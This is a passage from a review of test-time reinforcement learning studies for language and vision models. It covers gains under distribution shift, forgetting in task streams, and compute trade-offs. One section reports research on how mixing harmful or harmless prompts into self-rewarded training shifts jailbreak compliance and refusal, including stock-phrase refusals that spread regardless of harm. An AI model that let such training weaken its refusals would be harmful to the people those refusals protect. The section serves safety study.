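| MATH-500 | 20.0 | 51.8 | 82.8 | 21.8 |
| GPQA | 16.7 | 54.2 | 79.2 | 35.6 |

Adapting to GPQA's graduate science questions raised the AMC score by 28.9 points, about three-quarters of the 37.4 points gained by adapting to AMC itself. The model more likely gained these points by learning to finish its answers within the 3,072-token limit, since science questions are unlikely to have taught it that much contest mathematics.

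The GPQA results support the same conclusion. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the unadapted model's score of 9.1% suggests that it often gave no usable answer. After adapting to mathematics, it scored between 21.8% and 30.0%, which is close to chance. Wu and colleagues describe these results as strong generalisation across tasks, but much of the improvement may have come from the model giving usable answers more often.

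### Science and medicine

Bai and colleagues also tested their method on three datasets outside the usual mathematics benchmarks. MedMCQA contains multiple-choice medical questions, OpenBookQA contains questions that combine science facts with common sense, and the third is a sample from DeepMath-103K, a recent collection of mathematics problems.

| Test | Model | Unadapted | TTRL | TTVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
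| MedMCQA | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 49.8 | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 56.6 | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| OpenBookQA | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 65.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 77.2 | 78.9 | 81.2 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 82.6 | 87.5 | 90.7 |
| DeepMath sample | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 53.2 | 62.8 | 65.9 |

TTRL added only 1.5 points on medicine for each model, compared with 10.2 points for the Llama model and 21.0 for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 in the same paper. Bai and colleagues conclude that TTVS is effective in specialised domains, but its lead over TTRL on MedMCQA is about one point, and they don't report the variation between runs. They also call the DeepMath problems unseen because the dataset is recent, but some of the problems may be older than the dataset and may have been in the models' training data.

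Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct on medical questions about images. On SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans, accuracy rose from 26.2% to 30.0% with TTRL and 32.6% with SPINE. On MedXpertQA-MM, a harder clinical test, it rose from 17.2% to 22.6% with TTRL and 23.8% with SPINE. That test has five options per question, so the model started below the 20% expected from guessing and finished only slightly above it.

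The largest reported gain in medicine was 17.5 points, from SERPO's self-written rubrics on open-ended health conversations. In these conversations, unlike in multiple-choice questions, a rubric can reward a model for mentioning things it knows but usually leaves out, such as when to see a doctor.

### A new answer format compared with missing facts

Two studies adapted Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to GPQA with TTRL and reported very different gains:

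| Study | Unadapted | After TTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 4.1 | 25.4 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 24.9 | 26.1 |

The gain was 21.3 points in one study and 1.2 in the other, but the final scores are almost the same, and both are close to chance. The studies used different sampling and probably different prompts. In the first study, the model seems to have failed to give a usable answer letter on most questions before TTRL. TTRL corrected that, but scores stopped improving once further gains required scientific knowledge.

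The reward can repair the format of a model's answers. Suppose a physics question has options A to D, and of eight rollouts, three end in B, one ends in C, and four end in a sentence without a letter. The program finds no answer in those four, so B wins the vote. Each rollout that ends in B gets an advantage of +1.29 and each of the others gets −0.77, so the update makes the model more likely to end with a letter.

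This happens even if C is correct. If the program leaves rollouts without a letter out of the count, they can never win the vote, so the reward favours the required format whether or not the majority is right. Ending with a letter is also the same habit on every question, so updates from different questions reinforce one another, and a few questions may be enough to establish it.

Self-generated rewards cannot supply facts that the model lacks. Suppose a question asks which of four enzymes a new drug blocks, and the model has never encountered the drug. Of eight rollouts, four choose C, two choose A, and one each chooses B and D. If A is correct, the update reinforces the wrong answer, C. The program calculates the reward only from the rollouts, so it cannot identify a correct guess among them.

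If the model's most frequent answer is right on a quarter of such questions, its accuracy will stay near 25% while its answers become far more consistent. Wang and colleagues' study of majority-vote reliability showed that more rollouts cannot correct a wrong majority. Wrong majorities are more common on unfamiliar subjects. Maharana and colleagues similarly warn that, under severe shift, an image model's pseudo-labels can become unreliable and move its weights further from a good solution. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in SPINE, whose controls can keep training stable when the consensus is wrong but can't supply the right answer.

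Many questions fall between these cases, because a model may know a fact but recall it in only some of its rollouts. This could explain the gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge. Qwen3-1.7B scored 58.2% before adaptation, 65.4% with a majority vote and 71.2% after TTRL. Voting accounts for about half of the 13-point gain, and better formatting may account for some of the rest.

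### Recognising objects from 20 unlabelled images

In *TTRV*, Singh, Marjit and colleagues (2025) adapted models that take images as well as text. They turned object recognition into four-option questions and rewarded each of 32 sampled answers according to the share of samples that gave the same answer. For most results, they report adapting the model to 20 random test images and scoring it on the whole dataset. They used about 49,000 images from ImageNet, so the ImageNet score depends almost entirely on images the model had not adapted to.

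After adaptation, the score of InternVL3-2B, a model with about two billion weights, rose from 56.0% to 98.3% on ImageNet and from 37.2% to 89.7% on a set of textures. The adaptation used twenty photographs, too few to show the model what ImageNet's 1,000 categories look like. The older LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 97.7% on ImageNet without adaptation, so the four-option test was easy for a model that answered properly.

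Singh and colleagues likewise suggest that their method recovers abilities that instruction tuning had weakened, rather than adapting strongly to the new data. As evidence, they report that adapting InternVL2.5-4B to a single image from ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, raised accuracy from 79.5% to 85.0%. Images from only 4 of the 200 categories worked as well as images from all of them. Random rewards lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on this dataset, so the content of the reward mattered.

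In the main results, accuracy fell in only two of 48 combinations of model and dataset. In both, the model scored below chance before adaptation. InternVL3-2B, for example, scored 17.0% on yes-or-no questions before adaptation and 11.1% after. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must have either answered in an unusable form or consistently chosen the wrong letter. The prompt listed "no" as option A and "yes" as option B. A model that was right 83% of the time but took A to mean "yes" would score 17%, and a vote would reinforce that mistake. Adaptation can repair a format only if enough rollouts already use it correctly.

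TTRV's reward also penalises spread-out answers to the same image. This penalty is the same for every rollout in the group, so it cancels out of GRPO's advantages and should have had no effect. Yet Singh and colleagues report that adding it raised InternVL2.5-4B's accuracy on questions about diagrams from 53.1% to 61.1%. Either the code differs from the published formula or runs vary more than the paper suggests.

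### Photographs and sketches

ImageNet contains photographs, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the same categories. Comparing results on the two is the closest thing to a matched test of distribution shift in these experiments. Singh and colleagues adapted a separate copy of each model to each dataset.

| Model and number of images | Photographs | Sketches | Gap before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
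| InternVL3-2B, 20 | 56.0 → 98.3 | 62.2 → 94.7 | −6.2 → 3.6 |
| InternVL2.5-4B, 20 | 93.3 → 97.1 | 65.5 → 92.0 | 27.8 → 5.1 |
| InternVL3-8B, 20 | 79.5 → 91.4 | 54.5 → 53.8 | 25.0 → 37.6 |
| InternVL3-8B, 500 | 79.5 → 99.3 | 54.5 → 95.0 | 25.0 → 4.3 |

Only InternVL2.5-4B's results are consistent with the idea that adapting on 20 images helps a model handle sketches. InternVL3-2B did better on sketches than on photographs before adaptation, which suggests that its starting scores did not measure recognition. Adapting InternVL3-8B on 20 images improved its accuracy on photographs but not on sketches, so the gap between the two grew.

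The paper's main results supposedly come from 20 images, but those for InternVL3-8B match the appendix's figures for 500. With 20 images, the model's gain averaged 12.0 points across the eight recognition datasets, not the 29.0 in the main results.

### Reasoning about images on held-out questions

In *TTRSD*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter comparison. They adapted three models to 20 unlabelled examples in eight passes, then scored them on held-out questions from seven benchmarks of visual mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They used the same prompts before and after adaptation, asking for step-by-step reasoning each time. The table shows average accuracy.

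| Model | Unadapted | TTRL | TTRV | TTRSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 57.4 | 57.1 | 56.8 | 61.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | 32.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 | 42.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.0 | 29.7 | 40.7 | 46.3 |

Plain TTRL did not improve the average score of any of the models, and it lowered InternVL3-8B's score on a logic benchmark from 32.4% to 8.5%. When Wu and colleagues adapted a different model to image questions, TTRL raised its average over three benchmarks from 21.0% to 25.1%, but they did not report testing it on held-out questions. The two experiments also used different models and amounts of data, so comparing them does not show how much testing on held-out questions affects the results.

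TTRSD collects votes on the original image, a cropped copy and a smaller copy, because a model that misreads a diagram is likely to misread it the same way in every sample. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, this raised label accuracy to 22.2%, from 12.4% with votes on the original image alone. The method also updates only the 20% of tokens whose probabilities change most when the image is blanked out. On MathVista, InternVL3-2B scored 66.9% with these tokens, compared with 62.5% with a random 20% and 61.8% with all tokens.

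The gains again seem only loosely tied to the adaptation data. On MMMU, a test across many college subjects, InternVL3-8B improved by 3.0 points when it adapted to MMMU itself and by 9.2 points when it adapted to WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems. If the gains came from adapting to the test's own distribution, adapting to MMMU should have helped more. This is only one comparison, and chance may explain part of the difference.

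The wording of the prompt can matter as much as adaptation. On MathVista, TTRV raised InternVL3-8B from 38.8% to 50.4% with a prompt that asked only for the letter of the answer. In the TTRSD experiments, the unadapted model scored 56.4% when the prompt asked it to reason before answering. The two studies used different subsets of the questions, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

### Languages, law, code and agents

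None of the papers on TTRL, SPINE, TTVS, TTRV and TTRSD reports a separate score for a language other than English. SLAKE exists in both English and Chinese, but Wu and colleagues give a single figure for it. The English results do not show how well these methods would work in a language with little training data. Voting could help if the model understands a Swahili question in most rollouts, but it will reinforce the error if the model consistently misunderstands a word. Wu and colleagues also give no separate score for law, since they report only an overall score for MMLU, which includes legal questions.

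For code, the self-play method of Yoshiyama and colleagues helped only on tasks that the original model sometimes solved. A simple majority vote is harder to apply to code because correct programs can differ in every line. One could run the programs on the same inputs and vote on their outputs, but programs based on the same misreading of the task would still produce matching outputs.

Zuo and colleagues left agents, which act over many steps, and multi-step scientific reasoning to future work. Niu and colleagues include agents, robotics and speech recognition in their survey of test-time improvement, but the survey also covers external feedback from tools, environments and users, such as a failed software test. To learn from votes alone, an agent would have to attempt the same task several times from the same starting point, and a program would need to recognise when two attempts had reached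 the same result.

### A test that isolates distribution shift

A good test would change one property of the questions and keep the rest fixed. To test language, researchers could commission 1,000 mathematics problems after the model's training data ends and have people translate them into Swahili, leaving the mathematics and the correct answers unchanged. They would split the problems in half, keeping each problem and its translation together. Models would adapt to one half without answers and be scored only on the other.

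The researchers would adapt one copy of the model to the English questions and another to the Swahili ones, then score both copies on both languages. Suppose the results were:

| Adapted on | Held-out English | Held-out Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 |
| English questions | 68 | 47 |
| Swahili questions | 66 | 52 |

Adapting one copy of the model to Swahili raised its Swahili score by 12 points, but adapting another copy to English raised the Swahili score by 7. Only the 5-point difference is evidence of adaptation to the language. The other 7 points could come from finishing answers, following the format or reasoning more consistently. A third copy trained with random rewards would show how much training helps regardless of what is rewarded.

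The same design works for other kinds of shift. The same problem can ask for a number or offer four options, and it can describe a triangle in words or show it in a diagram. New subjects are harder to match because a chemistry question has no exact equivalent in mathematics. Researchers could instead choose familiar and unfamiliar questions with the same format and similar starting accuracy. They could also include questions about facts that nobody knew when the model's training data ended, such as the winner of a later election. A model cannot work out an arbitrary fact like this by reasoning, so a rise from 10% to 25%, the rate expected from guessing on four-option questions, would suggest better formatting.

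The test needs enough questions to detect a modest effect. With 500 held-out questions, if two copies of the model differ in correctness on 10% of them, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. That is small enough to detect a five-point difference but not a two-point one. The test would also need repeated runs, because training adds variation. In five runs of TTRSD with Qwen3-VL-4B, the standard deviation ranged from 0.2 to 1.3 points, depending on the benchmark.

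The researchers would have to choose the settings and the stopping point before seeing any correct answers from the shifted set.

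## Streams of prompts that change or mix tasks

A deployed model might receive a geometry problem, then some faulty code, then a question about a drug, all from different people and with no signal that the subject has changed. If the model adapts while handling these prompts, each update changes the weights it uses to answer the next person.

In July 2026, Maharana and colleagues observed that researchers had evaluated TTRL and related methods on one domain at a time, such as a single mathematics benchmark. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that TTRL usually makes several passes over the test questions before giving its final answers. A deployed model, however, has to answer each question as it arrives.

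In image classification, adapting over a long stream can eventually be worse than not adapting at all. On CIFAR-10-C, a network without adaptation misclassifies 43.5% of the corrupted images. Tent, which updates the network to make its predictions more confident, cuts the error to 20.7% in one pass through the 15 types of corruption. But Maharana and colleagues report that its error can exceed 50% after ten passes without a reset.

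### Forgetting without an answer key

Training on a new task can damage a model's older abilities because the tasks share weights, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Self-generated rewards make the damage harder to repair because the damaged model also produces the reward.

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem correctly in 60% of its rollouts and gives its most common wrong answer in 20%. It then trains on a thousand medical questions, which changes the weights it uses for both tasks. On the mathematics problem, the correct answer falls to 35% of rollouts and the wrong one rises to 40%. If similar problems return with an answer key, training will reward the correct answer and start to restore it. If the reward comes from a majority vote instead, the vote will usually pick the wrong answer, and training will make the correct one even less common.

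In *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*, Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B without labels on MATH-500, then on the general-knowledge test MMLU, then on the medical exam questions of MedQA, and measured accuracy on all three throughout. They compared their own method, ESRL, with TTRL and two of its variants, ECHO and EVOL-RL.

ESRL takes votes from 16 temporary copies of a central model, each with a little random noise added to its weights. Each copy answers the question once, and the majority answer determines the rewards used to update the central model. After every ten prompts, ESRL makes new copies from the latest weights. A KL penalty keeps the central model close to the original.

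Mathematical accuracy fell with every method after training moved on to the other subjects, but it fell more slowly with ESRL, which finished with the highest accuracy in all three domains. Models trained with TTRL or ECHO could still find many correct answers within 32 samples, so they had not lost the solutions altogether, but a single sample was much less likely to be correct. With EVOL-RL, responses became much shorter, and even 32 samples often contained no correct answer.

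Some of the decline came before the task changed. With ESRL, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to about 45% and then fell to 27% while the model was still training on mathematics. Hao and colleagues attribute this to their batches of two questions, which speed up early learning but let noisy pseudo-labels dominate training later. With batches of 20, accuracy rose smoothly, but only to about 10%. The learning rate may also have contributed, since it was 20 times the peak rate in the original TTRL experiments.

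The experiment does not closely resemble a real stream, because the model went through each dataset four or five times and the subject changed only twice. Most of the MATH-500 scores are whole percentages, which suggests a test set of about 100 problems. At that size, a score of 27% would have a standard error of more than four percentage points.

Better rewards might reduce the problem. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) turns standard benchmarks into sequences of tasks and finds that online reinforcement learning adapts best to updated facts but is sensitive to noisy rewards. Majority votes are noisy and cannot supply the new facts.

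### Penalties, resets and replay

*RL's Razor* (2025) found that KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much the model forgot, which is a reason to expect a KL penalty to reduce forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. The correlation between divergence and the drop in performance on other tasks was 0.52, so divergence would account for only about a quarter of the variation in forgetting.

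Both works compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, so neither tests the penalty with self-generated rewards. Hao and colleagues include a penalty in ESRL but do not remove it in any ablation, so its contribution to ESRL's results is unknown. A penalty strong enough to prevent forgetting may also prevent useful adaptation, because it discourages every change in behaviour on the prompts it covers.

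Another safeguard is to reset the model to its original weights. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) finds that existing methods time their resets poorly and lose adapted knowledge, and proposes resetting only part of the network when needed. Two methods for image models, CoTTA and PETAL, instead restore a random subset of the weights at intervals. If each step restored a random 1% of the weights, about 63% would return to their original values at least once in 100 steps. Maharana and colleagues found that both methods stayed stable over repeated rounds of corruption.

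Replay trains the model again on earlier material. If that material is labelled, a developer can store old questions with their correct answers, but without labels the program can store only answers that the model once gave consistently.

Wang and colleagues built such a cache into PC-Dr.DPO, their method for weakening updates when the vote is weak. The program stores the rollouts for a question the first time they all agree. If they all end in 204, for example, and a later vote on the same question gives 113, the program ignores that vote and trains the model to reproduce the stored responses.

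With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the full method scored 58.4%, compared with 56.3% without the replay cache, a difference of about ten problems out of 500. Pseudo-label accuracy also drifted down during the run without the cache. TTRL, a simpler method, scored 57.4% in the same study, so the more elaborate method outscored it only with the cache.

This test made many passes over one benchmark, so it measured forgetting within a task. In a stream where each question appears once, the cache would never be used, because it applies only when a stored question returns. A deployed system would have to bring back old questions itself. It would also preserve mistakes, since the model's sampled answers to a stored question may all have been the same wrong answer.

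### Separate adapters for separate tasks

Another option is to leave the original weights alone and put each adaptation in an adapter, a small set of extra weights, commonly using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *ReasonCACHE* (2026) notes that removing a LoRA adapter restores the original model exactly. It also reports that fine-tuning all the weights of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on mathematics substantially lowered the model's scores on three general benchmarks.

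Separate adapters keep an update for medical questions from reducing accuracy in mathematics, but the system has to choose the right adapter for each prompt. Lu and Kankanhalli (2026), in *Agentic-TTT*, trained a model to make this choice. For each query, it can answer with the frozen model, load an existing adapter, or create a new one with one of five adaptation methods. TTRL needs several similar questions, so the system collects them until it has enough.

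They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a stream of 176 queries from eight domains. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Domain | Frozen model | Always TTRL | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.6 | 63.1 | 70.1 |
| Code | 25.0 | 20.8 | 41.7 |
| General reasoning | 16.7 | 16.7 | 37.5 |
| Grid puzzles | 0 | 0 | 38.1 |
| Logic games | 36.7 | 60.0 | 73.4 |
| Medical questions | 40.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
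| Questions on a passage | 4.0 | 8.0 | 38.7 |
| Questions on long texts | 10.0 | 10.0 | 23.3 |
| Overall | 25.6 | 33.5 | 51.0 |

Using TTRL every time raised the score in four domains, made no difference in three and slightly lowered it on code. The learned chooser did better in all eight, but it could also pick methods that learn from a supplied document or from solved examples. Its training relied on automatic checks of whether its answers were correct, so it needed outside supervision before deployment.

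The gains are also weak evidence of how adaptation would perform on ordinary traffic, because Lu and Kankanhalli selected queries so that most would benefit from some form of adaptation. In a typical stream, more queries would need no adaptation, so the frozen model would be the right choice more often.

Some systems avoid forgetting in the weights by storing experience as text. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, compared this approach with TTRL on agents that carry out simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and tasks in a web browser (WebArena-Lite). With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the success rates were:

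| Method | Household tasks | Browser tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 66.4 | 25.0 |
| TTRL | 73.5 | 37.9 |
| Past interactions added to the prompt | 76.4 | 43.2 |
| StepLearn, which stores tested rules as text | 88.1 | 57.8 |

TTRL improved the agent on both benchmarks, but showing the model its past interactions helped more. StepLearn's larger lead comes partly from leaving the weights fixed and partly from checking its rules against what happens in the environment, such as an error message or a completed task. These outcomes are better evidence than agreement among samples.

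### Mathematics mixed with requests the model should refuse

A real stream also contains prompts that call for opposite behaviour: a model should solve a mathematics problem but refuse to help with a crime. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) examined how TTRL affects both abilities at once in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted five instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, without a KL penalty. They used three datasets: AMC problems alone, AMC problems mixed with about 50 harmful requests (60% of the number of AMC problems), and AMC problems mixed with 50 harmless instructions.

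A separate safety model judged how often each model complied with harmful requests. The table gives the percentages on JailbreakV-28k, one of three collections of such requests.

| Model | Before | After mathematics alone | After harmful mix | After harmless mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 | 24 | 5 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
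| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Adapting on mathematics alone changed compliance by at most six percentage points in 14 of 15 cases across the three collections. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B on one collection, where compliance fell from 35% to 5%.

Adding harmful requests usually made the models refuse more. Compliance fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, stayed the same in one and rose in one. The rise was in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose compliance went from 82% to 94%.

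Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but some don't. On the collection where Qwen2.5-1.5B became more compliant, Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 74% to zero, and Llama-3-8B stayed near 90%.

For these prompts, the program takes the last token of each response as the answer, which helps explain these exceptions. Refusals tend to end in the same few stock phrases, so their last tokens often match, while responses that comply end in many different ways.

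Suppose three of eight rollouts refuse and end in the same token, while the other five comply and end in five different tokens. Refusal wins the vote, although most rollouts complied. Each refusal gets an advantage of +1.29 and each compliant response gets −0.77, so the update makes refusal more likely. Compliance can win only when enough compliant responses share an ending. The researchers use this difference in endings to explain why refusal grew stronger much more readily than compliance.

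A model that refuses more often does not necessarily judge requests better, because the vote rewards a stock ending whether or not the request was harmful. These measurements also cover only harmful requests, so they cannot show whether the models began to refuse harmless ones.

### Why harmless instructions raised compliance

All five models complied with harmful requests more often after training on the harmless mix, with increases of 2 to 16 points. Khattar and colleagues suggest that TTRL rewarded the models for following instructions, and that this made them more likely to comply with requests they should have refused.

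However, the vote does not directly reward this habit. If all eight responses to a harmless instruction comply, those whose last tokens match earn a reward and the others earn nothing, so the updates to their shared tendency to comply should roughly cancel. The reward would favour compliance only if some rollouts refused or gave a stock reply and lost the vote.

GRPO's clipping is another possible cause. In the random-reward experiments by Shao and colleagues, clipping favoured behaviour that was already common, and a last-token vote on varied text is close to a random reward. Replacing the vote with a truly random reward would show whether the vote matters here.

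### The cost in mathematical accuracy

Both mixtures reduced what the models gained on AMC. The table gives pass@1, with JailbreakV-28k as the source of the harmful requests.

| Model | Before | After mathematics alone | After harmful mix | After harmless mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0 | 37.7 | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.2 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
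| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |

Llama-3.2-3B reached 31.5% after training on mathematics alone but only 18.1% after training on the harmful mix, below its starting score of 22.0%. Across the three collections of harmful requests, the Qwen models always kept part of their gain, while the Llama models ended below their starting scores in eight of nine cases. The smallest losses are uncertain because the paper reports inconsistent scores. It gives Llama-3-8B's score after training on mathematics alone as 14.0% in one comparison and 11.0% in another.

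Less practice at mathematics does not explain why scores fell below their starting values. The researchers ran the mixed experiments for 350 steps instead of 250 to make up for the added prompts. Harmful requests made up three-eighths of the data, so the mixed experiments still included about 219 steps' worth of mathematics.

The models' responses suggest a different cause. Rewards for stock phrases on one kind of prompt apparently encouraged stock answers on another, much like the collapse in which a model answered 1 to everything. During training on the harmful mix, Llama-3-8B began many AMC solutions with almost the same words, whatever the problem, and Llama-3.2-1B often called a problem a classic and gave the answer as 0. The lack of a KL penalty may have made these stock responses worse.

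Khattar and colleagues also tried a simple filter that gives a reward only when the majority answer is a number. It prevented both the change in refusals and the loss of accuracy with Qwen2.5-0.5B and the JailbreakV-28k mix, but it failed in other tests, where harmful responses also contained a numerical answer. The filter also stops the model from learning from any prompt that calls for an answer in words, and such prompts make up much of the stream.

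## What adaptation costs compared with sampling more answers

A majority vote over many samples uses the same signal as TTRL but doesn't change the weights, so a wrong vote affects only one answer. Changing the weights is worth the risk only if it achieves something voting can't. It could make the model more accurate than its majority vote was before adaptation, or it could reduce the compute needed for later answers by making one sample as accurate as a vote over 64.

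### The cost of adapting to 30 questions

With TTRL's settings, adapting to AIME 2024 requires generating 153,600 responses (30 questions × 64 rollouts × 80 passes). Voting once over 64 samples per question requires 1,920.

This calculation treats an "episode" as one pass over the test set. Zuo and colleagues don't define the word, but each episode must contain many updates. They list only 10 episodes for MATH-500, and Liu, He and colleagues (2025) used the same schedule in *ETTRL*, where the training curves run past 100 updates.

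The gradient updates take more compute than the sampling. Agarwal and colleagues use a standard rule that a model needs about two arithmetic operations per weight to generate a token and about six to train on one. For each question, TTRL generates 64 responses and trains on 32 of them. Sampling therefore takes 64 × 2 = 128 units of compute and training takes 32 × 6 = 192, for a total of 2.5 times the compute of sampling alone. At that ratio, adapting to AIME takes as much compute as generating 384,000 responses, or 200 votes of 64 responses each on every question.

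| Test set | Responses for one vote over 64 | Responses generated during TTRL | Total cost, in responses | Later questions needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1,920 | 153,600 | 384,000 | 6,100 |
| AMC | 5,312 | 159,360 | 398,400 | 6,300 |
| MATH-500 | 32,000 | 320,000 | 800,000 | 12,700 |

These estimates assume that all responses are equally long, but TTRL often shortens them considerably, which reduces the computation. The estimates are also a poor guide to running time, because a model generates a response one token at a time but can train on all its tokens at once. Sampling therefore takes up a larger share of the running time than of the computation.

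### When adaptation pays for itself

The last column is based on the assumption that one response from the adapted model is as good as a vote over 64 from the original. Each later question then saves 63 responses, so it would take about 6,100 questions (384,000 / 63) to offset the 384,000 responses used to adapt to one AIME exam. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so 6,100 questions is about 200 years of exams.

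An application that receives thousands of similar questions a day would reach the break-even point quickly. If responses shorten during adaptation and average half their original length over the whole run, about 3,000 questions are enough. But if a vote over 16 samples would have been good enough, adaptation saves only 15 responses per question, and the break-even point rises to 25,600 questions.

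The compute needed for adaptation depends mostly on the number of updates. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* needed only about ten updates on one example. With TTRL's rollout numbers, ten updates on one question would take as much compute as generating 1,600 responses. The compute saved on about 25 later questions would offset this.

This comparison assumes that the adapted model's single answers to new questions are as accurate as a vote over sampled answers. Zuo and colleagues compared the two on the questions the model had trained on, where it has an advantage. If its single answers are less accurate than the vote on new questions, the computation saved comes with more mistakes.

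### A fair vote would be much larger

After adaptation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved about one more AIME 2024 problem than the original model did by voting over 64 samples, using 200 times the compute. With that much compute, the original model could have voted over 12,800 samples per question.

Such a vote might be noticeably better. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 17% of the time and the most common wrong answer 12% of the time. The wrong answer beats the correct one in about 23% of votes over 64 samples, but in only about 1% of votes over 640 samples, which still use a twentieth of the compute that adaptation does. On a question like this, a larger vote would give most of the improvement that adaptation gives. It would not help where the model's most common answer is wrong. Zuo and colleagues did not run a comparison with equal compute, which would show how much of TTRL's advantage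 comes from correcting such answers.

### Sampling from a sharper distribution

Voting needs short answers that a program can compare. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed a way to sharpen a model that requires no training and also works on free text. The method samples directly from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole response to a power $\alpha$ and rescales the results. Training with a log-probability reward and a KL penalty leads to the same kind of distribution, and the paper's choice of $\alpha = 4$ corresponds to a penalty weight of 1/3.

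Lowering the temperature to 1/4 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but only one token at a time, without accounting for the tokens that follow. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model asked for 2 + 2. The model has a 40% chance of starting with a plan and a 60% chance of starting with a guess. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time, and guessing does so 55% of the time.

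| Response | Original | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, answers 4 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Plans, answers 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guesses, answers 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Guesses, answers 5 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Probability of a correct answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Guessing is the more likely first step, so a low temperature makes the model even more likely to guess, whereas the power distribution favours planning because the most likely complete response starts with planning.

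A real model has too many possible responses to list, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution whose total is unknown. The model writes 192 tokens, then goes back to a random position and rewrites everything after it. The algorithm keeps or rejects the new version by comparing how probable the two versions are. This rewriting step happens ten times before the model writes the next 192 tokens. On MATH-500, the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

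Ji and colleagues look ahead instead of rewriting. At each step, their method takes the eight most likely candidates, samples eight continuations of each, and favours those with probable continuations. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, this took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for the earlier method.

### Results against reinforcement learning

Ji and colleagues compared these methods with a vote and with GRPO on the same models. Their GRPO model was trained on true answers to problems from the MATH training set, so its results do not measure how well TTRL works. HumanEval is a set of Python programming tasks. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in per cent.

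| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Vote over 16 samples | 78.9 | 59.1 | 38.4 |
| Power sampling (Karan and Du) | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Power sampling (Ji and colleagues) | 75.8 | 60.4 | 40.9 |
| GRPO with true answers | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

With one model, a vote over 16 samples did as well on MATH-500 as training with an answer key, and lowering the temperature alone gave two-thirds of the gain from training. Training did better with two other models. With Qwen2.5-7B, training with GRPO reached 74.0%, compared with 67.0% for the vote and 70.8% for the newer form of power sampling. On HumanEval, whose problems are unlike those used in training, both forms of power sampling beat GRPO with both Qwen models.

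Apart from the vote and the newer form of power sampling, the scores in the table are identical to Karan and Du's, so they are not an independent replication. Karan and Du also list the same HumanEval and GPQA scores for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B under ordinary sampling, which may be a copying error. Their most dramatic result, a lead of almost 60 points over GRPO on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is partly due to GRPO lowering that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

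With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TTRL reached 83.4% on MATH-500, 4.5 points above the vote over 16 samples, but used about 100 times the compute. On GPQA it reached 27.7%, almost 11 points below the vote. These comparisons are rough because the TTRL and voting results come from different studies. The starting scores were similar, but the prompts and sampling settings may differ.

Karan and Du come closest to comparing the two approaches at equal compute. They estimate that power sampling generates about as many tokens as one GRPO pass with eight rollouts per question. Once weight updates are included, the GRPO pass uses about 3.6 times as much compute, though it runs only once, while power sampling has to be repeated for every question.

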